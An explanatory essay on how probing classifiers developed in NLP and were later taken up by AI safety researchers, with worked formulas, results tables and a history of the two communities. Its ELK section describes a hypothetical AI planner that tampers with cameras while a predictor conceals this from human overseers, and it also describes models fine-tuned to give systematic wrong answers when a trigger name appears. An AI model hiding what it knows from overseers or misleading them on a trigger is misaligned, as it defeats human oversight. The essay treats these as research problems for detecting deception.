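# The separation between NLP probing research and AI safety probing research

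## What a probe is, and who the two groups of researchers are

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to test whether those activations contain information about some property of the input. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, developed the method from about 2016, mostly to study what language models learn about grammar. From 2022, people working on AI safety used it to study truth, lying and harmful intent. They cited little of the earlier work, and some NLP researchers complained publicly that the safety researchers were reinventing the method. It is hard to judge whether the complaint is fair without knowing how the method works and where it misleads.

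### A linear probe, step by step

A language model processes a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every word, called activations or hidden states. A researcher picks one layer and one position, such as the last word, and copies the list there as a vector h, without changing the model.

Suppose the property of interest is grammatical number. The subject here is "keys", so the sentence gets the label 1, for plural; a sentence about a single key would get 0. A linear probe computes

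p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w has the same length as h, and b is a single number. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as the estimated probability that the subject is plural. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over thousands of labelled sentences, where y is the label. The researcher then runs the probe on sentences held out of the training set and counts how often it correctly classifies the subject as singular or plural. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe classifies sentences by how far along that direction their activations lie.

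Some probes are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which put one or more extra layers between h and the answer and so can pick up patterns that no single direction captures. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review from 2022, Belinkov writes any probe's score as a function of the probe, the probing dataset, the original model and the data that model was trained on. Comparing models by probe accuracy therefore requires keeping the other factors the same.

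The method has barely changed since. *LUMOS* (2026), a paper on how training data shapes language models' knowledge, applies it to a different label, whether the answer attached to a question is correct. The paper takes the vector at the last token (a word or piece of a word), trains a separate linear classifier on every layer, chooses the best layer on one set of examples and computes the final scores on another. The formula stays the same when the label changes, which is a large part of why a method built for grammar carried over so easily to safety.

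### What a high score leaves open

Suppose the probe gets 90% of held-out sentences right. Three situations could produce this result. First, the model may represent grammatical number, meaning that training gave it activations that mark the difference. Second, the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the representation h loses no information about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training examples can learn any task on top of it. To check for this, they measured how well the same probe learns arbitrary labels. Third, the data may leak the answer, because something simpler than grammatical number correlates with it in the sentences the researcher collected.

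*What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018), an early probing paper, used MLP probes to test whether the vector for a whole sentence carries the number (singular or plural) of its main subject. The probes were trained on 100,000 sentences, with equal numbers of singular and plural cases, so guessing scores 50.0%. An encoder (a network that turns a sentence into a vector) trained to translate English into German scored 90.9%. Comparison runs make this weaker evidence of grammatical knowledge than it appears. Averaging pretrained vectors for the individual words, which ignores their order, gave 82.1%. The same encoder architecture with random weights, fed those same word vectors, gave 85.8%, so training it to translate had added about five points. When the encoder was trained instead to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it scored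 80.7%, lower than with random weights.

Much of this comes from redundancy in ordinary language. Conneau and colleagues ensured that no subject noun appeared in both the training and the test sentences, but in 75.9% of the test sentences the subject's number was also the majority number for the whole sentence, so the other words indicated it. Their highest score, 95.1%, came from an encoder trained to reproduce the output of the same automatic parser that had supplied the labels, and they thought the result was probably an artifact.

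Choosing test data carefully closes some of these leaks. *Tabula nearly rasa* (2019) describes a probe for singular and plural in German, where different classes of noun form the plural in different ways. The probe was trained on some of those classes and tested on the others, so learning a rule tied to one ending would not have been enough.

Even when a probe detects a property that is present in a model's activations, the model may not use it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a survey, distinguishes this concern from the concern that the probe learned the task itself. Testing whether the model uses the property requires changing the activations and observing what happens. In an early example, *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues used a probe to read grammatical number from a language model's internal states, then to adjust those states while the model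 processed difficult sentences. The model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose sharply.

### Who counts as a member of which group

Researchers who train probes on language models fall roughly into two groups. One formed around the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and the BlackboxNLP workshop. The other came to probing through AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or through mechanistic interpretability. The latter term first meant reverse-engineering a network's computations, but now often covers any study of a network's internals.

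Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the split, sort papers by their lead authors' backgrounds and professional ties, regardless of what the papers do. They count a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability community or the alignment community associated with it, and as NLP if its lead authors have close ties to the ACL interpretability community.

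Sorting the researchers by method works less well than sorting them by community, because both groups train probes, study attention heads and intervene on activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to a 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, who counted activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another) as mechanistic but left out the paper he credited with the technique. The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas remarked in 2024 that the groups seemed to differ mainly in their social networks.

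Still, the rule has faults. A reader cannot apply it from the paper alone, because papers do not describe their authors' careers. It is also close to circular. People tend to cite people they know, so if membership depends on who you know, a finding that the two groups rarely cite each other is partly built into the definition. A sensible precaution is to decide membership from someone's earlier career before looking at the reference list. Saphra and Wiegreffe are also not neutral, since both had published interpretability work on the NLP side before they wrote the history.

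The rule also depends on where researchers started, and some later change fields. Samuel Bowman co-wrote a 2018 paper with Zhang that NLP researchers cite for comparing trained networks with random ones. In 2022 he led a paper on how humans might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a central safety topic. Julian Michael published a probing method at an NLP conference in 2020, with Jan Botha and Ian Tenney, and by 2023 was first author of work on using debate between AI systems to help human judges find the truth. Applied strictly, the rule keeps both of them in the NLP group permanently. That seems to misdescribe both careers, though it may be right about what each of them had read.

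Reference lists don't cleanly separate the two groups either, at least in recent papers. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) cites Conneau and other NLP researchers alongside the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in a single sentence defining probing. The rule is most useful for the years around 2022, when fewer people belonged to both groups.

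### Why safety researchers wanted probes

NLP researchers mostly wanted to know what a model had learned about language. Safety researchers had a more worrying case in mind, which Christiano's organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), named "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) in December 2021.

ARC imagined a model trained to predict what a set of cameras will show. A planning program uses the predictions to search for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the footage looks fine while something terrible happens out of view. The prediction model must in some sense register the tampering, since it predicts the results correctly, but people watching the footage wouldn't know about it. ELK is the problem of getting that information out of the model. EleutherAI is a research group that took up the problem. Its page *Eliciting Latent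 Knowledge* notes that the most common way to investigate what a model has encoded is some version of asking it. Asking is little help when the model's answers are in doubt.

The natural plan is to train a second component, a "reporter", to read the prediction model's internal state and answer questions about it, using cases where humans can check the answer. ARC objected that two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" reports what the internal state implies about the world, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would believe. The two give identical answers wherever people label the cases correctly.

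ARC ran a contest for ways around this, and *ELK prize results* discusses the entries and gives counterexamples. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the model's internal state, on the assumption that a human simulator would mostly ignore that state. ARC replied that a reporter could use the internal state as a random seed to pick any possible world consistent with the footage, then describe that world. Its answers would vary with the internal state but still not reveal whether anyone had touched the camera.

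A reporter of this sort is close to being a probe, and an NLP researcher would recognize the difficulty. Two properties occur together in the labelled data, and held-out examples of the same kind cannot show which one the probe has learned. ARC's version is harder because, in the cases ARC cared about, the human labels are wrong by assumption. Conneau and colleagues could, in principle, have written sentences in which the subject's number differs from that of every other noun, and labelled them correctly. So even a safety researcher who had read every NLP paper on probing would not have found a solution to ARC's problem.

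ARC invited discussion on the web forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. GreaterWrong's index page for the topic, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, lists dozens of posts that followed. ARC's report was theoretical, and experiments with probes came later. In one of the clearer experiments, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, Bob's answer was the correct sum with its first digit raised by one. They then trained linear probes only on Alice's examples and applied them to Bob's.

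The design deliberately reproduces ARC's ambiguity. The right answer and the model's output coincide on Alice's examples, so the labels do not determine which of the two the probe will track. In the middle layers, probes mostly tracked the right answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training ones. These results are encouraging but limited, because Mallen and colleagues introduced the errors themselves, through light fine-tuning that made a single name trigger them. A model that had learned to mislead people in some other way might not represent the truth where a probe could find it so easily.

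### Judging a charge of reinvention

"You reinvented this" can mean that a later author repeated a published test, failed to credit it, or merely asked a similar question. To keep these apart, each case needs the same three checks:

1. Was the earlier result public before the later paper appeared?
2. Did the first version of the later paper cite it?
3. Is the later control the same test, an adaptation, or a new one?

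The same paper can be cited under different years. Belinkov lists a well-known paper on linear probes by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio under 2016, when it first went online, while Mallen and colleagues list it under 2018. The date that matters is that of the earliest public version, because other people could read the paper from then on.

The first version of a paper is also the one to check for citations, because authors revise. Mallen and colleagues posted their paper in December 2023, but the current version cites work from 2024. A reference added after a complaint isn't evidence of what the researchers had read when they designed the experiment. A missing reference doesn't prove they were unaware of the work either, and many people cite a control without running it.

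Comparing the controls takes the most judgment. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend this to properties of whole sentences. Truth is a property of whole statements, so a safety researcher would have to adapt this control to use it. Controls with similar names can also measure different things. In Conneau's experiment, the random baseline was a probe trained as usual on a network with random weights, which measures how much of the score doesn't depend on training the network. Mallen and colleagues also report a random baseline, but they kept the trained network and drew the probe's weights at random ten million times, flipping any probe that scored below chance on the source data. This measures how often an arbitrary direction separates true from false by luck, so it is not a rediscovery of the older baseline.

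## 2016 to 2022: how NLP researchers learned to check probe accuracy

Several groups developed probing at about the same time. In 2015 Arne Köhn and Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, working separately, trained classifiers on word vectors (which represent a word the same way in every sentence) to see which grammatical and semantic properties they could predict from the vectors. Belinkov thinks these may be the first probing studies. In 2016 Allyson Ettinger and colleagues and Yossi Adi and colleagues did something similar with vectors for whole sentences. That year Xing Shi and colleagues also probed the hidden states of a translation system, and Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio probed the layers of image classifiers. Researchers usually turned to probing because they could measure how well a network did its job but knew very little about what its vectors contained.

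Early authors often took their scores at face value. Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues wrote that low accuracy suggested the hidden state did not represent the information. Conneau and colleagues took success at predicting verb tense to mean that the encoder stored readable tense information. But it isn't obvious what score counts as success. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. One baseline is to always guess the most common label, but it is very easy to beat. NLP researchers later published several harder baselines.

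### Networks with random weights

Researchers can find out how much of a probe's score comes from the network's training by also probing an untrained network. Conneau and colleagues had included this comparison in their 2018 paper. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, made it informative by also varying the amount of data used to train the probe.

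They used LSTMs, a type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and was standard before transformers. They trained copies of the same architecture on four tasks: translating English into German, predicting the next word, predicting neighbouring sentences, and reproducing the input. They left another copy untrained. They then trained an MLP probe to predict each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on, 45 tags in all) from the network's hidden state. As a baseline, they also scored the rule of giving each word its most frequent tag.

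| Share of labelled data used to train the probe | Best trained network | Untrained network | Most frequent tag per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.0 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 96.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |

With all the data, the untrained network was only about three points behind the best trained one, and it beat every network trained to reproduce its input. With 1% of the data, the untrained network fell twenty points behind and did worse than the most-frequent-tag rule.

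A random network still mixes each word with its neighbours in a fixed way, so different contexts produce different vectors. Zhang and Bowman guessed that a probe with enough examples could reach 93.8 on such a network by recognising particular combinations of words and memorising their tags. To check, they trained probes to name a nearby word from the hidden state, and the untrained networks did better than all the trained ones. So the trained networks' lead in tagging probably didn't come from better records of the surrounding words, and they concluded that these networks had learned some syntax.

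In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) fed pretrained word vectors into three kinds of random network and trained only a linear classifier on top. Across ten standard tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, the best random encoder scored on average only 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on a large hand-labelled dataset. It beat SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, by 0.4 points, but that comparison isn't entirely fair because SkipThought used older word vectors.

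They also ran Conneau's probing tasks. A random LSTM scored 84.0% at predicting whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, close to InferSent's 84.8% and SkipThought's 86.2%. Training helped more on some tasks that depend on word order, but not for every encoder. SkipThought scored 69.4% at detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped, against 62.9% for the best random network, while InferSent scored 57.3%, below the random network. Wieting and Kiela also warned that a random baseline should have as many dimensions as the trained encoder, because a classifier on a longer vector has more parameters to fit.

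"Random network" means different things in these two papers. Zhang and Bowman randomised everything, including the word vectors, so their comparison measures the total contribution of training. Wieting and Kiela kept pretrained word vectors and measured only what an encoder learned beyond them, which is a much tougher test. Anyone comparing results has to check which parts the researchers randomised.

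If a probe scores as well on a random network as on a trained one, the result gives no reason to think that training taught the property. If it scores higher on the trained network, the result is harder to interpret, because the size of the gap depends on the probe's training data. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the gap was three points or twenty depending on that data, and the method provides no rule for choosing which figure to report.

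### Control tasks and selectivity

A random network changes what the probe reads. Hewitt and Liang left the network alone and changed the labels. Their 2019 control for part-of-speech tagging works as follows. Take the word "run", which is a verb in some sentences and a noun in others. In the control task, the researchers draw one tag for "run" at random, say adjective, and every "run" in the training and test data gets that tag regardless of context. They do this for every word in the vocabulary, drawing tags in roughly their real proportions. If C(v) is the tag drawn for word v, the correct output for a sentence x₁, …, x_T is

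C(x₁), C(x₂), …, C(x_T).

Training could not have taught the network these tags, because nobody had invented them yet. To get them right, a probe has to work out from the vector which word it is looking at and then recall that word's tag. It can do this only for words it saw in training, which limits the possible score. Selectivity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

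Hewitt and Liang tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs. The rows below compare a linear probe with an MLP with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are about equally accurate on real tags. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raises accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on made-up ones, so most of the extra capacity only helps the probe memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely lowers accuracy on real tags and removes much of the capacity to memorise. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but Hewitt and Liang found that it didn't reliably help.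 With moderate dropout, the large MLP's accuracy on made-up tags rose to 93.4%.

The results were less clear on Hewitt and Liang's other task, in which the probe had to find which word each word depends on grammatically. The control gave each word an arbitrary rule, such as always pointing to the first word of the sentence. The one-layer MLP scored 92.3% on real grammar and 93.0% on the arbitrary rules, a selectivity of −0.7. Yet it was more accurate on real grammar than the simpler probe, which scored 89.0%. When Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, the one-layer MLP scored 90.5%, slightly below the simpler probe's 91.0%, but an MLP with two hidden layers scored 92.8%. Some grammatical information may not be available to a simple probe, so they allowed that a researcher might reasonably choose an MLP.

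Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear part-of-speech probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). A probe on an untrained version, with random weights above ELMo's word vectors, was 96.3% accurate, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Someone who compared only the accuracies of the second layer and the untrained version might conclude that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang argued that the probe on the untrained network relied on recognising words, which is harder to do from the second layer, so the second layer's probe must have used something else.

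This reading is reasonable, but the control task doesn't prove it, because it measures what a probe could memorise, not whether the probe memorised anything when it learned the real tags. A probe with low selectivity may still have read parts of speech directly from the network, though its accuracy is poor evidence that it did. The control also depends on words recurring with the same label, which makes it awkward to use for properties of whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it by assigning the random labels by position in a chain of reasoning, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review written for AI safety, teaches the original version.

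### The argument over simple probes

Most people in the field already believed that a probe should be simple, and Hewitt and Liang's results seemed to support this. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should instead use the best probe they can build, however complex.

Their argument starts from what probing is supposed to measure. If the question is how much a vector R reveals about a tag T, information theory already has a quantity for it, the mutual information:

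I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify a word's tag with no other information, and H(T | R) is the number still needed once you have the vector. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average loss on new data, in bits, is in expectation at least as large. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound, so choosing a weaker probe on purpose makes the estimate worse. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the structure, and Pimentel and colleagues called Hewitt and Liang's distinction between the two a "false dichotomy".

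Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the control task. Giving each word a single tag removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting, and the ideal solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words. A researcher who maximises selectivity therefore picks probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to prefer such probes, since people also learn a good deal of language by memorising.

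Still, they agreed that a probe needs a baseline. They proposed a control function c, which degrades the vector before the probe sees it, and measured the gain:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

The paper's main experiment replaced each vector from BERT, the Google language model that most NLP interpretability work of the period studied, with a vector for the word alone from an older system called fastText. The difference in results measures what BERT's use of context adds. In English, specifying a tag takes 3.61 bits on average. The fastText vector left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and BERT's vector left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. Across the eleven languages tested, BERT's vectors did better than fastText's in only five. For labelling grammatical relations, they did better in all eleven, by at most about 12%.

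G was negative for the six languages where BERT did worse than fastText. In theory this is impossible, because degrading a vector can't add information to it. The negative values came from estimation error, because with limited data the probes estimated the information in fastText vectors more accurately than the information in BERT's. The measured value of G therefore still depends on how hard it is for a probe to extract information from a vector.

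Pimentel and colleagues then gave a short proof that weakened the case for their own approach. If BERT never gives two different sentences exactly the same vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same argument applies to an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct, so mutual information cannot distinguish what a network learned in training from what was already in its input. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, but left others to define ease of extraction precisely.

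A month earlier, Voita and Titov had posted *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which measures something very close to this. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the network's vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can train a probe and send only the corrections to its predictions, but Bob doesn't have her probe, so she has to send him a description of that too. The description length is the total number of bits. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, a small probe can predict them and the message is short. A probe can also reach high accuracy by memorising thousands of exceptions, but describing that probe takes many bits.

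Voita and Titov computed the cost in two ways. The variational code pays for the probe's weights explicitly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The KL term measures how far β is from α. The sum is the code length of the labels given the probe.

The online code avoids sending weights. Alice sends a small first block of labels with no model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob both train the same probe on that block, she uses it to compress the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. With t₁ labels in the first block and S blocks in all,

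L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i+1), for i from 1 to S − 1,

where θᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns quickly from few examples gives a short code.

Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's data, using an MLP with two hidden layers. On ELMo's bottom layer, which has no context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the variational code was shorter for the real tags (163 kilobits) than for the random ones (267). One layer up, the code lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. They also tried ten probe settings on the bottom layer. The probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

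What I find most useful here is not a claim about ELMo at all, so it bears stating plainly:

 the earlier remedies were partial versions of this measure. Zhang and Bowman had separated trained from random networks by giving the probe less data, which is what the online code accounts for. Hewitt and Liang had shrunk the probe, which is what the variational code accounts for. Description length includes both costs, so nobody has to choose a data size or a probe size by hand.

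Measuring code length also made untrained networks easier to tell apart from trained ones. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, probes on ELMo's first contextual layer scored 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits respectively. An exception was the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the second layer's variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), although the online code was shorter for the trained one. A short code shows only that a probe can find the property easily, and the network may not use it.

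*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), by Zhu and Rudzicz, showed that control tasks and control functions are equivalent as long as the control is random, which suggests that the two sides disagreed less on this point than they seemed to. Pimentel returned to the subject in *Pareto Probing* (2020) with other co-authors, including Naomi Saphra, who later co-wrote the history of the split between the two communities. They argued that researchers can game either accuracy or simplicity alone, and should report the trade-off between them. This was a noticeable change from the earlier advice to use the best probe available.

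In 2022, *Probing via Prompting* reopened the question of control tasks. It tested a method that prompts the language model for the answer instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. By then, researchers had good reasons to run a control but had not agreed on which one.

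### Properties a model has no use for

All these measures concern how much a probe can read, and how easily. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether a probe can read only the properties a model needs. They trained models on data in which the property was useless.

The task was natural language inference: given two sentences, decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They built what they called a control dataset by keeping only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of the original 393,000. Because tense was the same in every example, it could not help a model choose an answer. They trained one model on this dataset and another on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed both for tense.

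The results were almost identical. For one LSTM model, the probe scored 82.8% when tense had been useless and 82.9% when it had varied, with chance at 50%. Probing for the grammatical number of the subject and object gave similar results.

Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained a comparable LSTM on the full dataset starting from random word vectors, tense accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But models trained from random word vectors on past-tense data alone still scored above chance, and about as well as those trained on mixed tenses.

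One weakness is that the researchers sorted the sentences by automatic rules, which matched the original probing dataset's tense labels only 89.4% of the time, so the past-tense data probably contained some sentences in other tenses. A second experiment avoided this problem by using artificial data. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the model had to determine whether both strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a letter c at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. The model got every answer right, and a probe could still detect whether the c was present with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for guessing.

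They also tried to remove the irrelevant letter, c, by training the model against a second classifier that tried to detect it. That classifier ended up at or below chance. But a fresh classifier trained on the finished model detected the c at least 94% of the time at every strength of suppression they tried, so the information was still there, and the training had only hidden it from the classifier used during training.

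So high probe accuracy doesn't imply that the model needs the property for its task. The experiments don't show which properties a model uses, and they involved small LSTMs and simple sums of word vectors, not transformers. The method is also awkward to apply because it requires retraining the model on data where the property never varies.

### Removing the property

A more direct test is to delete a property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT.

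They removed information with a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. First, train a linear probe for the property. In the simplest case the probe has a single direction w, and the procedure subtracts from each vector h the part that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

That probe is now useless because w·h′ = 0 for every input, but another direction may still carry some of the information. The method therefore trains a new probe on the altered vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does appreciably better than guessing the most common label. It then passes the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and counts how often BERT still predicts the right word.

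Removing directions from BERT's representations damages its predictions whatever information those directions contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the input in this version of the experiment included the word to be predicted.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
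|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, yet deleting that information did not harm word prediction. Deleting fine-grained parts of speech reduced word prediction accuracy to 12.3%, compared with 56.5% after random deletion. Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and importance across the six properties. Six is a small sample for a correlation, so the phrase boundary result is better evidence that high probe accuracy does not imply importance.

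Removing information about grammatical relations lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 87 points, the largest drop in the study. But the procedure had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy nearly as much. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, which is closer to how BERT was trained, accuracy was exactly 4.67% after either removal. By the paper's own rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

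In a second control, Elazar and colleagues tested whether the procedure had deleted more than the intended property. They gave the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine-grained parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in the second case the procedure had deleted other information too. They called this control "selectivity" and explained in a footnote that it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.

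Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses the information a probe finds, which probe accuracy alone can't show. However, it removes only information that linear probes can detect. If the property is still encoded nonlinearly, later layers might use it, so unchanged performance after the removal doesn't show that the model ignores the property. Repeated projection can also remove unrelated information when a property has many possible values, a problem that later erasure methods such as LEACE were designed to reduce.

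### Belinkov's review

Belinkov's review appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2022 and gathered most of this into about a dozen pages. A newcomer who looked for an introduction to probing in late 2022 could have started there. It groups the method's problems under five headings:

- **Comparisons and controls.** An accuracy figure means little without lower and upper bounds, such as a random network and the best score anyone has achieved on the task by other means.
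- **Choice of probe.** Researchers disagreed about how complex a probe should be, and changing the measure can change which representation looks better.
- **Correlation and causation.** A probe is trained separately from the model, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the property.
- **Datasets and tasks.** A dataset is an imperfect stand-in for a task, and few people had studied how the size or make-up of the probing data affects results.
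- **Properties chosen in advance.** A probe can find only what someone thought to label, which in practice often meant English grammar.

Belinkov compares two studies that bear on whether models use the features that probes find. Giulianelli and colleagues improved a model's handling of subject–verb agreement by adjusting its internal states, which suggests that probes can find features a model uses. Elazar's results suggest that they sometimes find features it doesn't use. These findings are compatible, since the experiments involved different models and properties, but they mean that a researcher has to test each case.

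In the review, Belinkov advises researchers to choose checks that suit their claim. They should measure the probe's complexity if they claim that a property is easy to extract, and intervene on the activations if they claim that the model uses it. He doesn't prescribe a standard procedure, and explicitly doesn't ask every study to run every control. He is also doubtful about absolute claims that a representation is good, and more comfortable with relative ones, such as that one representation makes a property easier to extract than another.

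For control experiments, he recommends control tasks for properties of words and control datasets for properties of sentences. A control dataset would have been hard to use when probing a large language model for truth, because it would mean retraining the model on text in which truth never varies. Random-network baselines, description length and interventions did not require this retraining, and all three were public by the end of 2020.

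## 2020 to 2023: a second community forms outside NLP conferences

By 2020, NLP researchers who studied the insides of language models had their own venues. The BlackboxNLP workshop, first held in November 2018, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference, and ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference in July 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many of these researchers had struggled to find an audience before the track existed. In March 2020, a group at OpenAI began posting about image classifiers on the website Distill, and mechanistic interpretability grew out of those posts.

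### From image classifiers to language models

The Distill series known as the Circuits thread ran until April 2021. Chris Olah and his colleagues tried to explain what a network's neurons do by examining the weights that connect them. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review of the field, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) give the example of curve detectors, which are neurons that respond to curves in an image. Later neurons combine their outputs to represent more complex features. A circuit is a group of such features and the weights that link them.

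Olah named this approach "mechanistic interpretability", and has since confirmed that he wanted to distinguish it from saliency methods, then the dominant way to interpret image classifiers. Saliency methods use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, to highlight the pixels that mattered most for a prediction. The resulting maps of the input give little information about what the network computed between input and output, and by 2020 many researchers had become sceptical of them.

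Olah's approach was new in computer vision. Researchers from the Circuits team later moved to Anthropic, and in December 2021 they started a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread, about language models. They compared their work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. In March 2022 they published a report on induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given the text "ABABA", some attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) locate an earlier "A" and others attend to what came after it, so the model predicts "B".

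This impressed NLP researchers too, because earlier studies had mostly described attention heads one at a time. But the contrast with saliency made much less sense in NLP, where researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency methods from computer vision. They had mostly used probes, attention maps, vector geometry and studies of single neurons. A newcomer who had learned that interpretability before Circuits meant saliency maps would have had little reason to look for this earlier work.

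Many of the people who joined came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many had come to believe that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models better could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they shared most of their work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invite-only workshops such as one at MIT in 2023. They rarely posted it on arXiv, the preprint server where most machine learning researchers post their papers.

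### How forum publishing works

The Alignment Forum officially opened on 29 October 2018, within weeks of the first BlackboxNLP workshop. Its founders, quoted on EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page, wanted an online hub where the top alignment researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could learn to contribute. The forum shares its software and database with LessWrong, a larger site whose users also write about rationality, philosophy and many other subjects.

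Anyone with an account can post on LessWrong, but the Alignment Forum is more selective. According to its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, it has about 50 to 100 members, who can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Everything on the forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, but the two sites keep separate karma (reputation) scores, according to the forum's *Welcome and FAQ*.

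When a non-member submits a post to the AI Alignment Forum, the post enters a queue. *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* promises a decision within three days and at least a one-sentence explanation for a rejection. The post goes up on LessWrong immediately, whether or not the Forum later accepts it. Anyone can read and discuss it there, and the author can keep editing it.

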